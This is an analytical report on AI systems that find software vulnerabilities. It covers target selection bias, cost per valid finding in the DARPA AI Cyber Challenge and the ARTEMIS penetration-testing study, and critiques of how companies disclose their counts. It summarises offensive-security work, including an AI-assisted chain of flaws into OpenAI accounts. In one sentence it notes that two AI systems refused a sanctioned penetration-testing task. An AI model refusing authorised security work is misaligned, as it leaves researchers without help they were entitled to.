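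Differences in the choice of target could produce almost exactly the shares Google found, even if there were no difference in skill. Suppose 60% of flaws in infrastructure software allow remote code execution, compared with 15% in other software, no matter who finds them. If 80% of AI discoveries but only 25% of other discoveries are in infrastructure, then 51% of AI discoveries and 26% of the others will allow remote code execution.

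The labels are a second problem, because the comparison group must contain AI discoveries that nobody credited to AI. Antipov reports that about 5,000 of the records from January to August mentioned the Linux kernel, whose maintainers were receiving many AI-assisted reports of minor bugs. If finders publicise AI's role mainly when a flaw is impressive, the flaws labelled as AI discoveries will look more serious than AI discoveries are overall.

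Remote code execution was also on Prins's 2025 list of flaws that AI systems found reliably. A test can show whether a command ran, so the high share of these flaws in Google's study fits Ellis's explanation. That share is evidence against the view that AI finds mostly trivial flaws, but it doesn't show whether AI can find errors in a company's business rules.

#### A case with real victims

One of the flaws covered in the study was clearly serious. Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, found on its own that outsiders could run commands on BeyondTrust's remote support products without logging in. Markovic reports that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. The attackers stole data and installed malicious software.

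Google described such confirmed attacks as an early indicator rather than an established trend, according to Mascellino. This is consistent with VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploited only about 1% of AI-assisted discoveries.

Verma found that 29 of 185 AI-discovered flaws (about 16%) had a public exploit, or working attack, compared with 4% of all 2026 records. The AI-discovered flaws may have been easier to exploit, but they may also have been in better-known software, or their finders may have published their own demonstrations.

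### Authentication and logic flaws found in 2026

Prins told CyberScoop that loopholes in workflows were very hard for an AI system to find because it would need to understand what an application was for and the business around it.

By 2026, AI systems were finding some flaws that depend on a program's purpose. Of the 95 public CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard, 12 describe failures to check someone's identity or permissions, or to confirm that data is authentic. They include:

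- a critical flaw in the messaging system Rocket.Chat that let an outsider obtain administrator rights without logging in
- a flaw in Gitea, a code-hosting program, that let someone with limited access to one project take data from others
- a flaw in Temporal, which manages automated business processes, that let a user alter or delete processes belonging to a separate group on the same system
- a flaw in the encryption library Botan that let an attacker bypass its certificate checks

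A tool that detects memory errors would not normally catch any of these, because the program runs as written without crashing. A model has to recognise that the code conflicts with its purpose, perhaps from the documentation, function names or similar checks elsewhere. Notebookcheck reports that Google considers this a growing ability of language models.

These examples suggest that AI can find more than crashes and injected scripts. However, they mostly involve rules that apply to almost every product, such as not letting a stranger become an administrator. Business rules vary much more, and the code often doesn't show whether a company meant to allow a particular discount or refund.

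Discovery can also depend on a person's first idea. Researchers at the security firm elttam found six ways to run code in Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. According to PentesterLab (2026), language models were much more useful to them for exploring variations on a promising idea than for finding the subtle flaws independently. This was one team's experience, but it shows why a sophisticated discovery credited to AI may still have needed a person to suggest where to look.

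A criminal case from 2026 is similarly ambiguous. CyberScoop reported that Google was fairly confident a group had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw, but had not determined whether AI had also found the flaw.

### Four kinds of target

The type of target affects both what an AI system can find and how it can check its work.

| Target | What helps the system | What limits the result |
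|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | It can read the code, run its own copy and repeat an attack freely | A flaw in the code may not be reachable in normal use |
| Live website without source code | A successful attack shows that the flaw affects a real service | The system sees only the site's responses, must follow the program's rules and can confirm fewer types of flaw |
| Prepared contest system | There is usually a flaw to find and an automatic test of success | The organisers have chosen the size and difficulty of the task |
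| Defended company network | Many machines and accounts offer possible ways in | Staff may detect the attack, and one flaw is rarely enough |

Most of the public evidence comes from open-source code, partly because researchers can search it without asking the owner. Models have also quickly become better at finding flaws in it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of flaws models could find in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

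That improvement would not carry over fully to a website whose code is secret. An agent can crash its own copy of a program thousands of times, but the same attempts on a live online shop could interrupt business or get the agent blocked. XBOW showed in 2025 that an AI system can find many flaws under these conditions, though its lead came from sites it had chosen because they looked promising.

Bug bounties, CTFs and advisories provide very little evidence about how well AI systems could attack defended company networks. An intruder has to get in, learn what machines exist, gain further permissions and avoid the people watching for attacks. The BeyondTrust flaw gave attackers a way in, but finding it required none of the later steps. A high score for finding flaws in code therefore does not measure how often an AI system could break into a company.

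### One afternoon with a WordPress plugin

In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience describes finding a real flaw in six hours with two freely available language models. The November 2026 case shows how much the choice of target matters.

Otto first asked Google's Gemini where a beginner should look. He wanted to avoid abandoned software that nobody used and projects like Linux that thousands of researchers had already examined. Gemini suggested plugins, the add-ons for the website software WordPress, and then specifically plugins that manage files. More than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities are in plugins.

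He settled on WPIDE, a plugin that lets administrators edit files and run code on a site. It had more than 40,000 active installations and a rating of 4.8 stars. He followed the AI's instructions and searched the plugin's code for places where it handled requests, though he did not at first understand the terms he was searching for.

Otto found a cross-site request forgery flaw, which can let an attacker use a logged-in administrator's browser to make unwanted changes. An outside organisation validated the report within 24 hours of submission, and the flaw received a CVE number. A summary of the article calls the flaw "critical", but Otto doubted that it would become the next php2shell, a set of PHP flaws that needed emergency fixes.

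Otto chose the plugin, ran the tools and submitted the report, so the discovery was AI-assisted. It is strong evidence that a beginner can now find a valid flaw in widely used software. Most of the decisions before the search made success more likely, so the discovery is much weaker evidence of how a beginner would do with other targets.

Professional researchers have had even more success with WordPress plugins. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes an automated system built by researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security. In 72 hours of scanning, it found more than 300 critical flaws, all of which the researchers confirmed by hand. Anthropic's service had much less success in November with curl, a single project that experts and other AI tools had searched repeatedly. Of 34 published reports, curl rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed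 six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. (Stenberg's initial verdicts, which covered 45 findings, included five vulnerabilities.)

AI has also succeeded against the core of WordPress, which is a harder target than its plugins. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) reports that researchers adapted a prompt used in a mathematical breakthrough and found a severe flaw within ten hours. It was the first in a decade to allow remote code execution in the core. Searchlight Cyber, whose team found the flaw, estimates that WordPress runs a third of the web.

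The discovery shows that an AI search can find flaws even in software that has been heavily used and inspected for years. It doesn't show how often such searches succeed, since unsuccessful runs on other well-tested projects attract little attention. Results may also change when researchers return to the same code. VulnCheck considers it unclear whether the high number of discoveries will last or is a temporary surge as people apply new models to different projects.

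### What a representative sample would require

To estimate how well an AI system performs in general, researchers would first have to define the software the estimate should cover, such as all open-source projects with at least 1,000 users or all websites of companies above a certain size. They would then choose targets from that group at random, before knowing which ones looked promising.

The mix of targets can considerably change the measured success rate. Suppose a system finds a serious flaw in 60% of small plugins and 10% of mature projects. If plugins make up 90% of the software, the overall success rate is 55%. Researchers who test equal numbers of each will report 35% unless they adjust for the true mix.

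The study would also need several rules that public records rarely follow:

- Researchers fix the model, tools, time and spending limit before they start.
- They record all human help, including advice about where to look.
- They publish the result for every target, including those where the system found nothing.
- Independent reviewers judge validity and severity without knowing whether a person or an AI system made the finding.
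- Human experts search the same targets under stated limits, if the aim is to compare them with AI.

A small study could detect only large differences. With 100 randomly chosen targets and a success rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take 400 targets.

Even then, nobody would know how many flaws the system had missed. One way to estimate the total is to run two independent searches and count the overlap. If one search finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The method assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. If two AI systems favour the same easy flaws, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

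Choosing targets at random is easiest with open-source code. On live websites and company networks, researchers need the owner's permission, and owners who agree to a test may have better security than those who refuse. A study of company networks would also have to record whether defenders noticed the intrusion and how far the AI system got before they stopped it.

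## Cost per valid vulnerability, AI systems and human researchers

A search with a recorded budget can show what each vulnerability cost to find. The most useful measure counts everything spent on the search and only those findings that are both real and new:

cost per valid finding = (computing + tooling + choosing targets + human steering and checking) ÷ valid, non-duplicate findings

The cost per valid vulnerability includes every run that found nothing. For example, a company might run an AI system on 20 projects at $300 each, then spend $2,000 on tooling, $400 on choosing the projects and $1,200 on paying people to check 20 suspected flaws, for a total of $9,600. Twelve of the flaws are real, but other researchers had already reported four of them. The eight valid findings therefore cost $1,200 each, although the company could truthfully announce that it had found a new flaw in a run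 that cost $300.

The same formula works for human researchers if it includes the hours they spend on searches that fail. Published figures for AI systems and for human researchers rarely cover every item in the formula.

### Why a bounty is a price

The bounty a program pays for a flaw depends on the flaw's severity and the program's budget, not on what the finder spent. A researcher who spends $6,000 worth of time finding four new flaws has a cost of $1,500 per flaw, whether the programs pay $200 or $20,000 for each. The program's own cost includes the bounty, platform fees and the time its staff spend on triage.

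DARPA paid finalists of its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) $830,000 in follow-up prizes for 83 vulnerabilities, an average of $10,000 each. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA had capped the prizes at $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team, so the average reflects what DARPA was willing to pay rather than what the teams spent.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues), an early attempt to put dollar values on AI hacking tasks, collected 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems for which bug bounty programs had paid between $10 and $30,485. Agents could detect, exploit or patch a flaw, and the benchmark recorded the bounty value of their successes. OpenAI's Codex agent patched 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%, even though the exploit task gave it details of the flaw. The dollar total depends heavily on a few flaws with large bounties, since one success worth $30,000 counts as much as 300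 worth $100. It also doesn't show what an agent would cost to run on software with no known flaws.

### DARPA's $152

The AIxCC final has the most complete public spending records of any AI search for vulnerabilities. According to slides by Carney, the seven teams spent about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models and the rest on cloud computing. The slides give a cost of about $152 per successful task, counting each proof, patch, report assessment or bundle as one task.

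The $152 figure is an average cost per task, not per vulnerability. Even by DARPA's definition, a system that proved a flaw, patched it and bundled the two had completed three tasks, which would cost about $456. Many readers have taken $152 as the cost of a vulnerability, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reported it as the average cost to find and patch one.

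The $152 figure is also hard to reconcile with the contest's results. At that price, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successful tasks. Zhang and colleagues published submission counts and accuracy rates that imply only about 430 unique correct submissions, or roughly $835 each. The language model bill alone was about $190 per correct submission.

Neither Carney's slides nor DARPA's statement explains the calculation. DARPA may have counted duplicates as successes. One system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, which would account for over half of the gap between 430 and 2,360. DARPA may also have excluded some of the spending, such as computing for failed tasks.

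The cost changes greatly with what goes into the denominator:

| What is counted | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, as implied by DARPA's figure | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions without duplicates | about 430 | about $835 |
| Correct proofs, counted separately for each team | 203 | about $1,770 |
| Different planted flaws found by at least one team | 54 | about $6,650 |
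| Different planted flaws patched by at least one team | 43 | about $8,350 |

Adding the 25 real flaws that Zhang and colleagues counted to the 54 planted ones lowers the cost per flaw to about $4,500, but some of the 25 were not vulnerabilities by the projects' standards.

#### Which figure to compare with people

The $6,650 is the right figure to compare with the cost of a crowd's search. In a bug bounty program, many people search the same software independently and often find the same flaws, as the seven systems did. The crowd's cost would have to include the time of everyone who took part, including people who found nothing or reported a flaw after someone else had.

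Someone deciding whether to hire a tester or run one AI system needs the cost for a single system:

| Team | Total spending | Share spent on language models | Correct proofs | Cost per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31,800 | 36% | 34 | $940 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 3% | 41 | $970 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 53% | 28 | $1,410 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 5% | 28 | $2,060 |
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 28% | 43 | $2,400 |
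| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 16% | 28 | $2,690 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 8% | 1 | $7,800 |

The winner, Team Atlanta, was among the more expensive teams. The contest gave more points for patches than for proofs, so a team could find flaws cheaply and still score badly. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-lowest cost per proof, but Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that the team spent $379 per point, more than twice as much as Theori ($151) or Trail of Bits itself ($181).

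All these figures exclude the cost of building the systems. Trail of Bits reports that each finalist received $2 million to develop its system in the year before the final. Charging the full $14 million for all seven to the 54 planted flaws would bring the cost of each to about $266,000, but this would be unfair because the teams can reuse the systems. Spread over 10,000 later findings, the $14 million would add $1,400 to the cost of each.

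The organisers' work in choosing and preparing the projects is missing too, and an ordinary search would have to pay for it.

DARPA compared the $152 cost of a task with the price of a finding, citing bug bounties worth hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a DARPA interview, Kathleen Fisher made a better comparison, to the time a person would need for the same task. But no people attempted the challenges in the final, so the contest provides no data on that time.

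### What companies say they spent

#### XBOW

XBOW's bounties did not cover the cost of running its system in 2025, though many payouts were still pending. Its founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the system was "quite compute intensive and not cheap".

This loss doesn't show that XBOW's findings were expensive, because many of its reports went to unpaid programs and would have lost money however cheap they were to produce. The estimate that the company earned less than $40,000 doesn't indicate its costs, which could have been $30,000 or several million.

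#### Hacktron's attack on OpenAI

A 2026 case appears more profitable. Three researchers, including Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron, used Anthropic's Claude models to combine two flaws in OpenAI's systems and gain access to employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent under $3,000 on the models and received a $6,500 bounty, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026).

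That leaves at least $3,500 to pay for the researchers' time. At $60 an hour, roughly the average salary of a US penetration tester, $3,500 pays for about 58 hours, or 19 hours each. If they worked longer, the bounty did not cover the full cost. The $3,000 in model fees covers only a search that succeeded. If the team had also spent $3,000 on each of two other companies and found nothing, the model fees would have been $9,000 for one successful attack.

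The case also shows that a bounty may be a poor measure of a finding's value. A criminal with access to OpenAI's employee accounts could have done far more than $6,500 in damage.

#### Searches that find little

Trent Brunson, Trail of Bits' director of research and development, warned in *Cybersecurity Dive* that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on language models without realising it and get only uninformative bugs in return. This was his impression rather than a measurement, and Trail of Bits offers a cheaper open-source tool. Still, any average cost per flaw should include searches that find nothing useful. Suppose three companies each spend $60,000, and one finds ten valid flaws while the other two find none. The successful company can report a cost of $6,000 per flaw, but the average across all three is $18,000 per flaw.

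### ARTEMIS and ten professional testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison of costs. The study tested AI agents and ten security professionals on the live computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines, some reachable only from inside the university's private network. The agents and the professionals all started with the permissions of a student account.

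Each professional received a flat $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before submission. Each of its two versions ran for 16 hours, but the comparison counts only the first ten. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the individual tasks.

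The mixed version submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and came second out of the 15 ranked entrants, behind one professional. The GPT-5 version also submitted 11, but only six were valid, and it came seventh. The ranking used a score that combined the severity and technical difficulty of the findings.

The version of Lin and colleagues' system that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional's salary of $60. Their summary mentions the second place and then a cost of $18 an hour, but that cost is for a different version, which used GPT-5 and cost $18.21 an hour in model fees.

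#### Cost per valid finding

The cost per valid finding in the table is ten hours of spending divided by the number of valid findings. The calculation assumes a steady rate of spending for each version of ARTEMIS and $60 an hour for the professionals' time. The last column also includes an hour of checking, at $60, for every submission, valid or not.

| | Submissions | Valid | Search cost per valid finding | With checking |
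|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 9 | $66 | $139 |
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | $87 | $149 |

Excluding the cost of checking submissions, the professionals cost nearly three times as much per valid vulnerability as the GPT-5 version. Including one hour of checking per submission removes almost all of the GPT-5 version's advantage, because nearly half its reports were wrong and someone would still have had to read them. Only two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid.

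The best professionals cost less per valid vulnerability than the mixed version of ARTEMIS, even before the cost of checking findings is included. Two of them found 13 valid vulnerabilities each, at a search cost of about $46 per vulnerability, although one had studied the network beforehand. The two least productive professionals found three each, at $200 per vulnerability. The cost therefore varied more among the professionals than between people and ARTEMIS, which an average for "human researchers" would not show.

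The result also depends on how people are paid. The professionals received $20,000, or $290 for each of their 69 valid findings. Because they often found the same flaws, these findings covered only 49 different ones, at $408 each. A salary of $60 an hour excludes benefits, office costs and a consultancy's profit, so a client who hired a firm would pay more.

The AI figures cover only model fees, not the cost of building and supervising ARTEMIS. For safety, a member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them. At $60 an hour, ten hours of observation would have cost $600, more than the model fees of either version. Adding this would raise the search cost of both versions to about $130 per valid finding, above the professionals' $87. In ordinary use, one person could watch several agents, or a company might decide that nobody needed to watch them.

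#### Whether the findings were comparable

The cheap findings were not trivial. On Lin and colleagues' severity scale, which runs from 1 (informational) to 8 (critical), valid findings averaged 6.0 for the mixed version, about 5.0 for the professionals and 4.8 for the GPT-5 version.

ARTEMIS and the professionals found different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it handled graphical interfaces badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that none of the professionals reported, since their browsers refused to load its page. A university that replaced its testers with ARTEMIS because it was cheaper would have missed some serious flaws, and the cost per finding doesn't reflect that.

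When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could carry out the attacks but had not recognised where to look. Hints take an expert's time, so a search with hints might find more flaws but would also cost more per hour.

Lin and colleagues caution that the sample was too small for statistical tests. The network's defenders also knew about the study and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the results do not show the cost of breaking into a defended network. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Three other AI systems in the study found nothing. Two refused the task, and one got stuck at an early stage. A buyer who had tried those first would have to include their cost in the total.

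### When models become cheaper

Lower model prices reduce only part of the cost. In the DARPA final, language models accounted for 23% of spending, so free models would have lowered the cost per planted flaw from about $6,650 to $5,130 if the teams had used them the same way. Most of the money went on the computers that ran the systems and tested many inputs.

In work that relies mainly on a language model, human time becomes the largest cost as model prices fall. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes another test by Pedhapati, who used Claude to develop an attack on the software behind the Chrome browser. It cost $2,283 and took about a week, with 20 hours of his guidance. The attack was not a new finding because it targeted an outdated version, but the test is one of the few with figures for both the AI system and the person. The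 table treats the $2,283 as model fees and values his time at $60 an hour.

| Model price | Model fees | Human guidance | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $2,283 | $1,200 | $3,483 | 34% |
| One tenth | $228 | $1,200 | $1,428 | 84% |
| One hundredth | $23 | $1,200 | $1,223 | 98% |

The first tenfold price cut saves about $2,050, and the second only about $205. After that, a better model helps mainly if it needs less guidance.

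Checking an AI system's work can already cost far more than the work itself. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Claude Code's patches, the model fees came to $120, but a person spent a week checking the results, which would cost about $2,400 at the average penetration tester's salary. Claude Code correctly patched 33 flaws, so each successful patch cost less than $4 in model fees and about $73 in human time. The check was necessary because it led the researchers to reject more than a third of the patches.

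Improving a model's accuracy can save more money than cutting its price. Suppose a model charges $10 for each suspected flaw, an expert spends two hours checking it at $60 an hour, and half the suspected flaws are real. Each valid finding costs $260. Cutting the model's price by 90% lowers that to $242. Raising the share of real flaws to 90% at the original price lowers it to about $144.

Cheaper models also encourage longer searches, which produce more suspected flaws to check. Most of the suspected flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are still waiting for outside review. A company can avoid the expense of checking its findings by sending them to maintainers unchecked, but the maintainers then have to do the work. At $60 an hour, a report that takes a maintainer four hours to assess costs the project $240, even if the AI system produced it for a few cents.

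## How companies disclose their results

Most published results come from the companies that built the AI systems. These companies choose which figures to release, so even accurate figures can mislead readers.

### True statements that mislead

A contest entrant can quote the rank it held at the most flattering point in the contest. Alias Robotics emphasised that its agent was 22nd of 8,129 teams at Cyber Apocalypse when the company stopped it, but the agent finished 859th.

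Companies also report successes without the number of attempts. In May 2026 Anthropic published an update on Project Glasswing, which uses the Mythos Preview model to search for software flaws. It reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs and that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but it did not give the rate. The share of false alarms would be 9% if the model had flagged 2,200 possible bugs and 50% if it had flagged 4,000. Anthropic also reported that customers had used another of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but did not say how many patches had failed.

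Another common problem is counting suspected flaws as vulnerabilities. In the same update, Anthropic reported 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software, which was the model's own estimate. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. Anthropic calculated that, at that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed. It gave no such breakdown for its total of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed that total to itself and its partners in one place and to the partners alone in another, so readers can't tell whether it includes the 6,202.

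Finally, a company may call a system autonomous even if people filter its output. XBOW calls its system fully autonomous, although it says its staff reviewed every HackerOne finding before submission. Suppose a system reports 100 possible flaws, staff discard 40 as mistakes, and program owners accept 54 of the remaining 60. The company can report that owners accepted 90% of its submissions, although only 54% of the system's original findings were correct.

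### How Anthropic's ledger works

A company can't safely describe an unfixed flaw, so outsiders often have to take its word that the flaw exists. Anthropic's public ledger, launched on May 22, 2026, partly solves this problem.

For each finding, Anthropic writes a document that includes the project, the flaw's location, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. A hash function (SHA-3-512) turns the document into a short code called a hash. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing even one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can practically reconstruct the document from its hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits Anthropic to the document's content without revealing it.

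According to Anthropic, the ledger reveals each finding in three steps:

1. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date.
2. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the ledger adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date.
3. When the disclosure period ends, the ledger names the project and the type of flaw. Anyone can then download the original document and check that it produces the same hash.

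If Anthropic secretly changed a rating in the document from medium to critical, the document's hash would no longer match the one the company had published. But a matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, since a company can also publish the hash of a document that contains a mistake.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes each commitment date from its own records and warns that the date can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. To prove that Anthropic knew of a flaw before a rival did, someone would need a dated copy of the ledger. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On November 2 it had 7,349 entries, so more than 30,000 of the 37,966 suspected flaws had no published hash.

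### VulnCheck's three audits

#### June

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck first examined Anthropic's ledger on June 9 and found that the company had not updated it since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Ten undisclosed findings were already past the 90-day deadline in Anthropic's policy, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days.

He also found the policy unclear. One rule was to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but another set a 45-day wait after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two rules may refer to different amounts of detail.

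Anthropic reported 1,596 of the 23,019 suspected flaws it had found to maintainers in about 60 days. Garrity calculated that clearing the backlog at that pace would take about 2.4 years, though many of the suspected flaws might never need a report.

#### September

By September 8, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity also found that the main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers, while a separate list of CVE records had 70. He suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not reviewed it enough, but he had no direct evidence.

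Some of the gap between 421 and 202 comes from fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Outsiders can't fully reconcile the two totals, however, because Anthropic's glossary defines the dashboard's term, "patched upstream", but not the ledger's term, "fixed". By November the gap had grown, with totals of 629 and 217.

Garrity also objected that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. A finding's official reveal date could therefore fall before the public could read about it. Anthropic's notes list later updates on October 2 and November 2, so updates have become more frequent.

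Eighteen of the revealed findings had a patch before Anthropic reported them. This supports Garrity's warning that a long queue gives other people time to find the same flaws.

#### November

The ledger grew quickly over the next two months. The November figures come from VulnCheck and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Status in the ledger | September 8 | November 2 |
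|---|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 193 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |

In its ledger, Anthropic marks a finding as a "duplicate" if it turns out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings, and as "withdrawn" if it repeats an issue that was already known. The jump in duplicates therefore means that more than a fifth of the ledger's entries repeated other entries. This is a different problem from the one Garrity warned about in September, although he took the jump as proof of his warning.

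If Anthropic edits a finding's details, the finding gets a new hash and the old entry becomes "withdrawn", so the number of withdrawals doesn't show how many findings were false alarms.

VulnCheck also asked how Anthropic's true positive rate could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals were increasing. A duplicate counts as valid if the bug is real, so more duplicates would not lower the rate. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

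VulnCheck gave Anthropic too much credit by describing all 7,349 entries as "made public", because each entry omits the affected project's name until the disclosure period ends.

### Overdue findings and new deadlines

On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity findings were past its own deadlines and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, until about mid-December, but did not say how many findings were overdue.

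Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines for reports sent from January 1, 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, compares them with the old ones:

| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
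| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's reason is that different AI models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for months. Google's Project Zero is making a similar change. Its disclosure deadline will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

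Shorter deadlines will make Anthropic's claims easier to check only if the company meets them. Its revised policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows 14-day extensions and other exceptions. The company will also usually accept the maintainer's severity rating when they disagree, so a maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium could gain 15 days.

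The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. The exemption could be large, since most of the reports Anthropic had sent by November had not gone through its usual outside review.

### Schneier's criticism and Anthropic's case

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on June 8, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details.

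Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One reader replied that he couldn't know this without the data he complained was missing. Anthropic's May update did cite some outside evidence from XBOW, which had called Mythos a significant improvement over all existing models on a test of attacks on web software. But Stenberg, after seeing one scan of curl, found no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools. Schneier's complaint about missing data is therefore better supported than his claim about the model.

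Anthropic had given its side in the May update, before Schneier's post. It made three main arguments.

#### Secrecy protects users

Software companies and researchers usually keep a flaw private for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch. This gives users time to install the fix before attackers learn the details. Anthropic wrote that describing its partners' findings sooner would put users at risk, and promised to share more once patches were widely installed.

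An Anthropic spokeswoman, quoted by Tech Brew, said that the company's partners had initially asked for the confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic later adapted them so the partners could share important information.

The argument is a good reason to withhold a flaw's location but not overall figures, because attackers would gain almost nothing from learning Cloudflare's false positive rate or how many of Anthropic's reports are overdue.

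#### People can review only so many findings

Anthropic attributed much of its backlog to the time human review takes. Some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) offers projects that join it reports as soon as a scan is finished, without human review. This speeds up disclosure, but maintainers then have to check the reports themselves, as curl found in November.

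#### Patches take time

By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical bugs that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons: most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fixed bugs without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

The first reason was convincing in May but is much weaker now. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports of all severities by then. Even if all 629 patches listed in November were for those early reports, about 60% of them would still have no known fix after more than five months. (The true share could be lower if many of the early reports were duplicates.)

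Anthropic reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, so it would leave out the slowest cases.

Maintainers could work faster if AI systems wrote the patches, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can. But Mierczuk and colleagues concluded from their tests that AI-written patches still need oversight from engineers who know the code. A shortage of skilled people may therefore still explain many of the delays.

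### Who benefits from each account

Anthropic sells AI models, and its May update also promoted Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its services at the end of its audits. Cornelißen, who checked VulnCheck's figures, runs his own AI search for vulnerabilities. He contrasts his careful checking with mass reporting and says maintainers have fixed 80% of his 120 findings.

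Unlike AI companies, companies that sell human skill benefit from results that favor people over AI. HackerOne sells access to security researchers and Hack The Box sells training, although both also sell AI-related products or services. Some critics of AI companies build rival tools, including the makers of pwnkit, the former researcher who looked up XBOW's earnings, and Cecuro.

These interests can influence which figures a company emphasises, though they don't make the figures wrong. VulnCheck compared the 217 findings marked fixed with all 37,966 suspected flaws, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%. Anthropic's dashboard shows patches for 12% of the reported flaws. The 12% is the fairer measure of what happened to the reports, since maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws they haven't been told about. The 0.6% mainly reflects how few of the suspected flaws had been reported to maintainers.

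Journalists can also confuse the totals. Poireault described 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276 valid findings, but they were 92% of those findings. The 13% was their share of all the suspected flaws.

### What outsiders would need to check a result

flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) advises buyers to ask AI security companies for reproduction steps and verified, fixed CVE records instead of counts of findings. Adam Shostack, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, asks for the number of vulnerabilities found per watt on a standard chip, which would help show whether results come from a better model or a bigger budget.

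A company's report would need to include:

- the final rank in any contest or leaderboard, the scoring rule and the number of active entrants
- every target the system attempted, including those where it found nothing
- separate totals for suspected flaws, flaws confirmed by reviewers, reports accepted by recipients, duplicates and fixes, with a definition of each
- what people did before, during and after each run, how long it took them and how many findings they discarded
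- the model, the computing power used and the total cost
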